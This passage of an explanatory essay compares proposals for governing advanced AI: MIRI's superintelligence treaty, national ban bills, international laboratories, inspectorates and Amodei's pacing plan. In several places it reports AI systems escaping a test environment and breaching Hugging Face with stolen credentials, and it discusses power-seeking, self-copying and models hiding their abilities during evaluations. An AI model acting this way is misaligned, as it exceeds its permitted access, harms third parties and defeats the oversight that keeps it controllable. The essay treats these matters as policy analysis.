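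Exempting a laboratory from a compute limit may also conflict with the reason for the limit. States might forbid training runs above a certain size because they cannot rule out that a larger run would produce something dangerous. An exempt laboratory would have little purpose unless it exceeded the limit, so it would do exactly what the states had decided was too dangerous. Raising the limit would not help, because the laboratory would then work above the higher one.

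Supporters of a laboratory can reply that a safe limit depends on who is training the model. A limit for competing companies has to account for haste, theft and poor supervision. MAGIC, the exclusive consortium, is supposed to have none of these problems. It would take small steps and stop if it could not prove the next one safe. Governments already let a few high-security laboratories keep viruses that nobody else may handle. Some research on controlling powerful models may also be impossible without powerful models to study.

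This reply is reasonable for models slightly above the limit. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because researchers in a virus laboratory know roughly what their viruses can do and how to contain them, and nobody knows either about superintelligence. A MAGIC that waited for proof would amount to a halt anyway, so the disagreement is partly about whether a laboratory with the chips, the staff and several impatient governments behind it would wait.

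The two proposals also differ in the order of steps. Under MAGIC, the laboratory would open first and then work out how to control advanced AI. The MIRI team wants control research to succeed first, and lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt.

A laboratory might try to save time by having AI systems do the research on control, as some companies hope to. The MIRI team doubts this would work. Early AGI systems may not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. The people in charge would also need to know that the systems were trying to help, or that they could get useful work out of systems that were not, and the team thinks it would be hard to be confident of either.

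### Four scenarios

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), Barnett and Scher had already compared four main ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They assessed how each would affect the risks of losing control of AI, misuse by malicious groups, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule.

In the "Light-Touch" scenario, governments regulate companies about as lightly as they do now. Competition continues, and Barnett and Scher doubt that governments would stay out of it once they saw how much military power was at stake. In the "US National Project" scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. The project might lose control of what it built or provoke a war with China, and if it succeeded, a very small group could end up with unchecked power. In the "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, countries hold each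 other back by threatening to attack any project that gets too far ahead. This works only if they can see how far their rivals have progressed and can reliably stop them.

Of their four scenarios, Barnett and Scher prefer "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments first build the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development and later agree to use them. They consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in the other three. An international laboratory is not one of the four, but their objection to the American project would partly apply to it, since it would also be trying to build AI it might not be able to control. Joint ownership would do more to reduce the risks of war and dictatorship than the risk of losing control.

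Governments could prepare the off switch before they agree on how dangerous AI is, because even a government that doubts the risk may want to be able to stop a training run in an emergency.

### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has fifteen articles. In the first, the parties promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence and to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from doing so. They also promise to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop it in countries that have not joined.

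Article II defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the definition is of little use for enforcement. Instead, the treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

**Who decides (Article III).** All states may join, but an Executive Council controls the agreement. The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it acts only when both agree. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. In an emergency, its director-general can tighten or change the limits immediately, but these changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its status is politically sensitive, so the drafters suggest that it could follow the rules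 and accept inspections without signing. It already does this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

**Training (Article IV).** The limits depend on the amount of computing power used:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
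| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is the one that MAGIC's designers chose two years earlier. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. One was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and whose weights anyone can download. People could keep using these models, because nobody can recall weights that are already public, but the separate limit on further training would prevent large improvements to them.

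The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. They also admit that nobody knows how much training would be dangerous, so they set the limit on training low.

Even under this treaty, the technical body can allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles or safety evaluations, unless the United States or China objects. This differs from a standing exemption for a laboratory trying to build more capable general systems. But the technical body would still have to judge in advance which large models were harmless, and the drafters say nobody can do this reliably.

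**Chips (Articles V to VII).** Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. An unregistered cluster of that size, running at a realistic speed, would reach the 10²² FLOP limit in about a week, so its owner could do medium-sized training without permission. It would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, above which training would be prohibited.

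Companies could keep their data centres and keep running existing models. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The Council could limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that no country could stockpile enough to leave the treaty and quickly build superintelligence.

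Under Articles VIII and IX, the treaty would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would continue. The technical body would decide which restricted research to allow under supervision and which to ban. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research.

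The restrictions on research are probably the part of the treaty that scientists would like least, and the drafters say they are not enthusiastic about them either. The treaty includes them because better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² after about four years, and anyone could train it without approval. American and Chinese officials could monitor research by interviewing researchers, following where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which makes monitoring easier than it sounds, although millions of people know the basics of AI.

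**Suspicions and disputes (Articles X and XI).** Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum. If the Council ordered an inspection of a suspicious site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council can act only if both its members, the United States and China, agree, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft relies instead on each country's intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned. A party accused of breaking the rules would have five days to explain itself.

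Under Article XII, countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. This is partly meant to encourage them to join, since members could own both under supervision. A member could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres if there was credible evidence that any country, member or not, was using it to try to build superintelligence. The member would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but non-members would have made no such promise.

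**Changing and leaving the treaty (Articles XIII to XV).** The technical body would test newly trained models to see whether the limits were still low enough, and members would review the treaty every three years. A country could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, a phrase borrowed from arms-control treaties. It would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country that left would therefore give up most of its AI industry, and the other members could still attack it if it tried to rebuild. The drafters note that North Korea left the NPT despite the prospect of sanctions, and they hope that losing the hardware will be a stronger deterrent.

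The drafters acknowledge that the world would lose useful technology, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and the powers needed to track chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They think this last danger is smaller than that of leaving superintelligence to perhaps ten people at a private company.

They also say that the treaty would have to come soon. It restricts training models much more than using them, because in August 2025 the team did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research. If data centres were already running models that could, inspectors would have to check what people were using them for, which would be more intrusive and perhaps impossible. The team's assessment of existing models is now more than a year old, and governments signing a treaty today would have to repeat it for much stronger models.

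### How a halt would end

MIRI intends its proposed ban on superintelligence to be temporary, and the last of the six stages in its plan is the "safe implementation of superintelligence". The team suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had years of success in solving alignment problems, experts agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, there were strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first. The team thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough.

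The treaty's fifteen articles include none of these conditions. Under Article XIV, the Executive Council can amend the treaty by agreement, while other members can only make recommendations. The United States and China could therefore lift the halt worldwide if both agreed, and either could keep it in place by refusing.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, tries to work out what a treaty should specify instead. He imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a limit on training compute and would raise it in steps. The event that allows each step is called a "relaxation condition". He looked at eight comparable arrangements, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified what success would end the whole treaty. Their terms for ending mostly covered countries that wanted to leave early.

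Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. An accurate condition is one that is met only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies are doing everything they can to meet it on paper. A verifiable one leaves little room for dispute about whether it has been met. A good condition should also leave governments enough freedom that they are willing to sign and comply, and it helps if earlier treaties have used something similar successfully. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are his ratings:

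| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
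| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness is the only condition that Finke rates highly for accuracy. It covers research on controlling AI and also society's ability to cope with cyberattacks, unemployment and other effects. But it is hard to decide how much progress is enough. A council of experts could estimate the risk of extinction, but governments might disagree with the council about which risks matter or how much risk to accept.

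There are more specific tests, though none is sufficient by itself. Researchers might have to prove mathematically that a system meets certain safety requirements, which many developers think is impossible in practice. Or they might have to explain a model's output completely in terms of concepts that people can understand. A third option is to pay testers to try to break a model's safeguards. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours on one system, and none of them got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days, so governments would have been wrong to relax a treaty on the basis of the first result.

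Counting incidents is easier, but a period without disasters would give governments little evidence about the stronger models they were about to allow. Someone who wanted to keep the ban could also deliberately cause an incident.

Finke lists a global development project among the ways to end a ban because some of the risk comes from competition, which would resume if states lifted the limit for everyone at once. A single project would leave everyone else under the old limit, which would make caution easier but would not guarantee it. Governments can easily check whether such a project exists, but Finke rates the accuracy of this condition as medium because the project's existence does not show that it can control what it builds. The project would still need its own rules about when to continue.

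Another drawback is that states might never agree to start the project, because it would need an unusual amount of cooperation and might become more powerful than some of them. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt for everyone by staying out.

Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Any country could withdraw on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, and he wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the treaty starts building one.

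When governments disagree, the MIRI treaty's halt therefore continues until both Washington and Beijing want to end it, while Finke's ends after five years unless the parties agree to extend it. A government that wanted to resume development could wait and then refuse to extend Finke's treaty, and its companies could use the time to prepare. This makes Finke's version easier to sign but much less useful to anyone who thinks alignment may take decades. His short notice period also conflicts with MIRI's aim of making withdrawal slow and difficult.

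### The bills in London and Washington

The demand for a ban has moved from research papers into politics in about a year. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for going ahead. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Neither MIRI nor Finke proposes the second condition, which would let the public refuse superintelligence even if scientists thought it was safe.

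In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked the British government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with similar aims in September, which ControlAI had drafted with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as the first step towards an international agreement.

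The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft does not mention FLOP. The bill that Sobel introduced has nearly the same definition, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Under the draft, anyone who developed such a system intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

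No such system is known to exist, so the rules on "precursors" would matter more at first. One precursor is automated AI research. A person could go to prison for life for having AI systems do a substantial part of this research without a human specifying or approving the work before each important stage. A company could presumably continue by having someone approve each stage, and the rule's effect would then depend on how carefully that person reviewed the work. The draft also lists four dangerous skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Deliberately making a model materially better at doing any of these independently would be a crime. Developers would also have to take precautions against improving these skills by accident, which could be difficult because a model that gets better at programming may also get better at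 hacking.

The draft makes no exemption for a public laboratory. Its prohibitions apply to the Crown, meaning the government itself, and the home secretary would have to seek a treaty that prohibited superintelligence for all its parties. The draft sets no end date for the ban, so Parliament would have to repeal or amend it. Finke suggests that limits on dangerous abilities might not need an end date as limits on computing power do, because they would target the danger directly. But he regards setting such limits as an unsolved problem, because a determined developer could get around any existing way of measuring those abilities.

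The draft applies only if a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. A company doing its research in London probably could not avoid the law by renting computers abroad, but it could do so by moving the whole project to another country.

The House of Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November 2026. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further, because the government did not support it and bills from individual MPs rarely become law. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports. Sobel argues that the bill will make the government confront the threat, and wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

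US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The second criterion is close to MIRI's definition, but the first is much broader, and a court would have to decide which human abilities a system must exceed, and by how much.

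The bill would also pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Unlike the ban on superintelligence, the pause therefore has an end, though a vague one. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Republicans controlled Congress, and the Los Angeles Times gave it little chance of passing.

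ControlAI is also asking for a smaller measure, emergency powers over AI. Its proposal, *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, would also write a definition of superintelligence into British law, possibly the first legal definition anywhere. Like MIRI's off switch, such powers could appeal to people who do not support a ban.

Passing both bills would not stop development in other countries. The MIRI team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A national ban could still be worth having if other countries followed, or if it made a government's offer to negotiate more believable. But most of the risk reduction its supporters expect would have to come from the treaty.

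## International research or inspection while companies keep building

Governments that reject a ban can take milder measures while leaving AI development to companies. They can pay for shared safety research, send in inspectors, or agree on how fast the most capable systems may improve. In October 2023, an open letter from Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and other experts called for a treaty that would combine a worldwide limit on training compute, a "CERN for AI safety" and a compliance commission similar to the IAEA (PRWeb, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*, 2023). Others have since developed the research body and the inspectorate as separate plans. They disagree about whether the world mainly lacks knowledge of how to make AI safe or the power to make companies act on that knowledge.

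### A laboratory beside the companies

*Building CERN for AI*, which the Centre for Future Generations published in early 2025, is a detailed plan, mainly for Europe, for a laboratory without exclusive rights. European businesses are 40–70% behind American ones in adopting AI, and the Centre thinks distrust is one reason, so the laboratory would try to make general-purpose AI trustworthy. Its researchers would study how models work inside and how to make them reliable, build the most promising ideas into large systems, apply those systems to social problems, and work on better hardware.

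The laboratory would use both outside and in-house teams. Its programme directors would have wide freedom to choose and fund teams at universities and companies, as programme managers do at ARPA, the American defence research agency. In-house teams would do work that needs tight security or a quick exchange of ideas.

Member countries would keep final control through a board of representatives. Two boards of independent experts, one for the laboratory's mission and one for scaling and deployment, would give public feedback, but a warning from them would not by itself stop a training run. The first members would be European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others could join later in a lower tier, which would protect sensitive technology. The Centre suggests making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a form that EU law provides for research partnerships.

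The requested €30–35 billion is about €10–12 billion a year. Most of it would come from the EU, member countries and private partners, and the laboratory would also earn money by licensing its technology and renting out computing power. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The Centre replies that the richest developer will not necessarily win, since the Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with relatively few resources. DeepSeek's success is encouraging, but it does not show that a public body answering to dozens of governments could do the same.

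The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would do only safety research, on a larger scale and with better coordination than scattered teams can manage. They warn that companies might not give the project enough access to their models, and that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they may be more useful.

Access also depends on politics. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. If the US government can deny access to a close ally's testers, it can also deny access to an international project.

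### How research could help without stopping anyone

A research body that cannot stop companies from building can still lower R₀, the risk in a world without an agreement. For example, if its researchers found an inexpensive way to detect deception in a model, they could publish it and every developer could use it. This would not require Washington and Beijing to agree on anything, which is a large advantage over the plans in the last two sections.

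But the safety tax limits what companies would adopt voluntarily. Unless a regulator required it, companies probably wouldn't use a method that made a model much safer but half as useful. In line with this, Ho and colleagues gave safety research a "maybe" as a way of ensuring safe development, but gave a "yes" to setting safety standards and helping countries apply them.

They also speculate that countries might accept limits on AI more readily if doing so also gave them a share in a joint project or access to its models. In that case, a laboratory with no power over companies could still help indirectly by making a later agreement more likely.

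The European laboratory might also end up competing to build frontier AI. The Centre calls it a foundation for "frontier AI development" and wants it to turn good ideas into cutting-edge systems. The critic who called a CERN for AI a distraction expects such a laboratory to trail the leading companies by two or three generations of models. A laboratory that far behind would put little competitive pressure on the companies, but it would need their permission to study the most dangerous systems. If it caught up, it could study such systems directly, but it would be another frontier developer. The AI Safety Project largely avoids adding a competitor because it need not train frontier models, though it depends even more on the companies' goodwill.

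### Inspectors first

The same critic thinks enforcement and political will are in short supply, not research, and so prefers an inspectorate to a laboratory. Inspectors might change what companies gain by racing, which a research centre with no authority does not do. The idea of inspection already has some support. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have called for some form of international oversight.

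The critic wants governments to agree on red lines first and create a body to verify them afterwards. The ozone treaties developed this way, with a general convention before the detailed controls of the Montreal Protocol. The critic also uses a nuclear example, which fits less well because the IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty that gave it most of its present inspection work. Governments can evidently start with either the rules or the body that verifies them.

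In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an agreement on red lines for AI to take effect by the end of 2026, but they did not specify the lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* points to an earlier statement that many of them had also signed, which would ban AI that copies itself, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks on its own or deliberately does badly on tests to hide its abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to breach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. That looks very much like an autonomous cyberattack, and governments had not agreed on how to respond to one.

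The list also shows why enforcement and research are hard to separate. An inspector can count chips and check whether a company follows its own procedures. But enforcing a red line against power-seeking requires a test for power-seeking, and the model might hide its abilities during the test. An inspectorate that enforced such red lines would need much of the research that a safety laboratory would do.

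### Belfield's route to inspections

Belfield explains how an inspectorate could grow from national rules. Companies would first tell their government about a planned frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually might need approval before starting. They would also have to protect their models better. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The largest data centres would report their usage to auditors, and independent testers would examine a model before its release.

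An International AI Agency would then make these national systems consistent. It would begin by testing new models, building on the existing network of national AI safety institutes. Once governments agreed on safeguards, it would monitor compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come last.

Belfield's agency would get its leverage from a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their national rules. Many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has six to 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore withhold the chips. This would put strong pressure on countries that have to import them, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or on China if it succeeds in making its own.

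The plan also depends on computing power staying important. Belfield says there would be much less reason for the plan if algorithms improved enough, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

Belfield thought the national rules were already under way, partly because an American executive order required companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. As of October 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically for frontier models, and the administration opposed binding rules that could hinder innovation, according to NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI*.

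Inspection begins to resemble the ban if a regulator can refuse a training run. But the MIRI treaty would make large training runs illegal unless an international body grants an exception, while Belfield would let them continue until a regulator finds a particular run too dangerous. Much then depends on the burden of proof, because a regulator that must demonstrate danger will stop very few runs, while one that demands proof of safety may stop nearly all of them.

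### A treaty that waits for a signal

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a compromise called the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would let development continue until government AI safety institutes judged that AI was too close to escaping human control. They would then halt potentially unsafe training within their borders. A company could still build a more general system if it showed a regulator that the chance of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year.

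The idea builds on "if-then commitments", in which the parties decide in advance what they will do if a test finds a certain dangerous ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others had recommended these commitments in the journal *Science*. Also in 2024, scientists from China and the West agreed that countries should adopt "tripwires" and rules for registering and disclosing models, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

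A conditional treaty is easier to sign than a halt because a government that doubts the danger gives up almost nothing today, and its companies lose nothing unless the signal comes. If it does, the government has already promised to act and may have built the means to do so.

One reader asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. The Observatory itself warns that a new breakthrough could lead to AGI after only a few months of training. In those months, the institutes would have to notice the danger and convince rival governments, which would have to stop their companies. That might be possible with trained inspectors and a rehearsed shutdown procedure, but probably not if governments put off these preparations until the signal came.

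The exemption for safe systems may also be harder to qualify for than it looks. A risk of 0.002% a year means one loss of control in about 50,000 years. The Observatory takes the figure from nuclear reactors, whose engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody has comparable data for a new AI system.

### The campaign for a slower pace

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatures soon passed 1,200.

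Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies wanted Washington's help. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. An outside authority can change this by requiring them all to slow down together.

The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to slow down later. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and also stressed that it was for preparation. Even a government that wanted to slow every frontier company by the same amount would not currently know how to measure or verify their pace.

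Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for an actual slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI systems could pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposes three steps:

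1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training process. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this agreement would be legally difficult and need government support.
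3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes the other two more believable, because outsiders have little reason to trust a promise to go slowly if they cannot see what a company is training. But evaluators inside one company cannot slow its rivals, so most of the delay has to come from the later steps. In the meantime, Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards together and the United States to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Denying China chips may preserve time for an American slowdown, but it could also make Beijing less willing to join the third step.

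In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely.

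Critics object to both the plan and the person proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote the first essay. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help preserve the leader's position. This is a good reason to let someone else decide how fast development should go, even though it does not make the argument for a slowdown wrong.

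Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, encourages others to do the same, and has safety standards that are far too low. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but expected research to continue at much the same speed, with companies perhaps withholding new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities would reduce misuse by customers but do little about either of Amodei's reasons for the call, since automated AI research takes place inside companies and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

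### The scientists' letter on containment

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, published a letter about keeping AI systems contained, whatever the speed of development. The letter had 499 signatories by 19 October, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026). dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's three recommendations. Organisations that develop, use or test models capable of cyberattacks should at first "default to air gapping" them, which means cutting them off from the internet and other outside networks. Governments and experts should help establish an international body to standardise safer ways of giving models outside access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually make the failures public.

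In an interview reported by Arab48 (2026), Toby Walsh, a signatory at the University of New South Wales, compared the body's role in AI to that of accident investigators in aviation. He thinks basic measures such as isolating tests and giving models fewer permissions could have prevented some of the recent breaches. He also says countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations, which makes this one of the easier forms of cooperation to imagine between rivals.

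Isolating a model is a good way to prevent escapes during testing. It is less useful when customers want the model to send emails and buy things, and the scientists accept that such models need outside access. InfoCom reports that the scientists want developers to limit what a connected model may do, because nobody can yet predict its behaviour well. The proposed body, which does not yet have staff or legal authority, would have to turn that principle into rules.

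Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he sees the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of a threat to humanity's existence. Someone who agrees with him could still support a register of failures, since engineers also learn from failures. The disagreement is a bigger problem for a conditional treaty, because Amodei and LeCun looked at similar events and only Amodei saw a reason to slow down.

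### Whether delay only postpones the danger

People who want a ban, such as Miotti, reply that a slower race leads to the same outcome. Amodei had a similar doubt about calls for a pause in 2023, when he thought researchers could do little with the extra time because models were too weak to show the behaviour that needed studying. He now thinks that current models offer plenty to learn from, and that "an extra year or two" of alignment work before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk.

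How much a delay helps depends on how quickly the research is succeeding. Suppose that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe unless researchers first learn to control it, and that each year of work has a 10% chance of solving the problem (an invented figure). Two extra years would multiply the chance that the problem is still unsolved by 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which cuts the risk by about a fifth. Cutting it in half would require a yearly chance of about 29%. If the yearly chance is near zero, a delay does little more than postpone the catastrophe.

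The MIRI team thinks even five years might be too short. But the yearly chance of success may be higher if development slows than if it halts, because researchers would keep receiving somewhat stronger models to study. This matters if they can learn about the dangers of advanced AI only from systems that resemble it. However, one of those models may be the first that they cannot control.

Delay also has a downside. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors found a cure for a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a slowdown will mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived, so a delay needs to bring a real reduction in risk.

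It is more likely to do so if it ends when researchers have solved the problem rather than after a set time. Amodei wants companies to take adequate time to make each model safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. But he describes the evaluators' job as checking, reporting and helping to assess, which does not give them the power to stop a company that is unwilling to wait any longer.

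## The case for neither: national lead, competition and technical work

Evaluators, treaties and shared laboratories all limit the freedom of companies or states to build AI. Some people who reject both the laboratory and the ban doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. Others think it could but expect a treaty to fail or do more harm than good.

### The danger is small or manageable

Yann LeCun regards the recent security breaches as engineering failures. He expects engineers to make AI safe much as they made passenger jets safe, by improving the design over many years. He also thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and understand the physical world poorly. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he sketches a different machine, which would predict the results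 of its possible actions and choose the action with the lowest "cost". Designers would fix some of the costs permanently, and these could include a penalty for harming people.

If LeCun is right, a limit on large training runs would restrict useful products that could never become the kind of system the limit is meant to prevent. A shared laboratory would also be premature, because nobody could yet say what kind of system its researchers should learn to control.

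But the designers of LeCun's machine would have to get its cost function right. A machine that is good at finding actions with a low cost would also be good at finding harmful ones that nobody thought to penalise. Engineers could learn from plane crashes because plenty of people were still alive to investigate them, which might not be true after an AI catastrophe.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in hospitals, so people have time to add audits, monitoring and ways to shut a system down. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient, for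 example by improving its defences against hacking, than restrict who may build AI. They fear that restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few developers, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would do serious harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

They are probably right about hospitals. However, an AI company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for customers, and unreleased models can also do damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

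### What a ban would cost

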